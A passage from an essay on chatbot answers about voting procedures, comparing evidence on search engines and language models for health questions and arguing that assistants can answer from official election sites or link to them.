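There is more evidence on where people go instead, mostly for health questions. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, a survey of US residents, found that most still turned to search engines first for these questions. When Pichel and Losada (2024) tested both sources on 150 health questions, search engines answered 50% to 70% correctly, and language models working from memory answered about 80% correctly. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than chatbots did.

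These results support the worry about worse sources, but the trial by Bean and colleagues is evidence against it. Its control group relied mostly on search engines and familiar websites, and did at least as well as the people with chatbots. Search results may contain more errors than a chatbot's answer and still serve people well if they know which site to trust. Many people in the UK know the NHS site, but fewer may know which office runs their local election, so there is good reason to give them a link to that office's site.

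When chatbots stopped declining the prompts in NewsGuard's audits, they gave more false answers and more correct refutations. But those prompts were about false news claims. Questions about voting procedures are different because a single official page can answer them.

For voting procedures, an assistant could also answer only from official election sites and redirect the user when those sites don't have the answer. Masanneck's neurology test had an artificial advantage because the researchers knew that the approved sites held the answers. Official election sites do list polling hours and registration deadlines, so an assistant has that advantage in practice if it knows where the voter lives.
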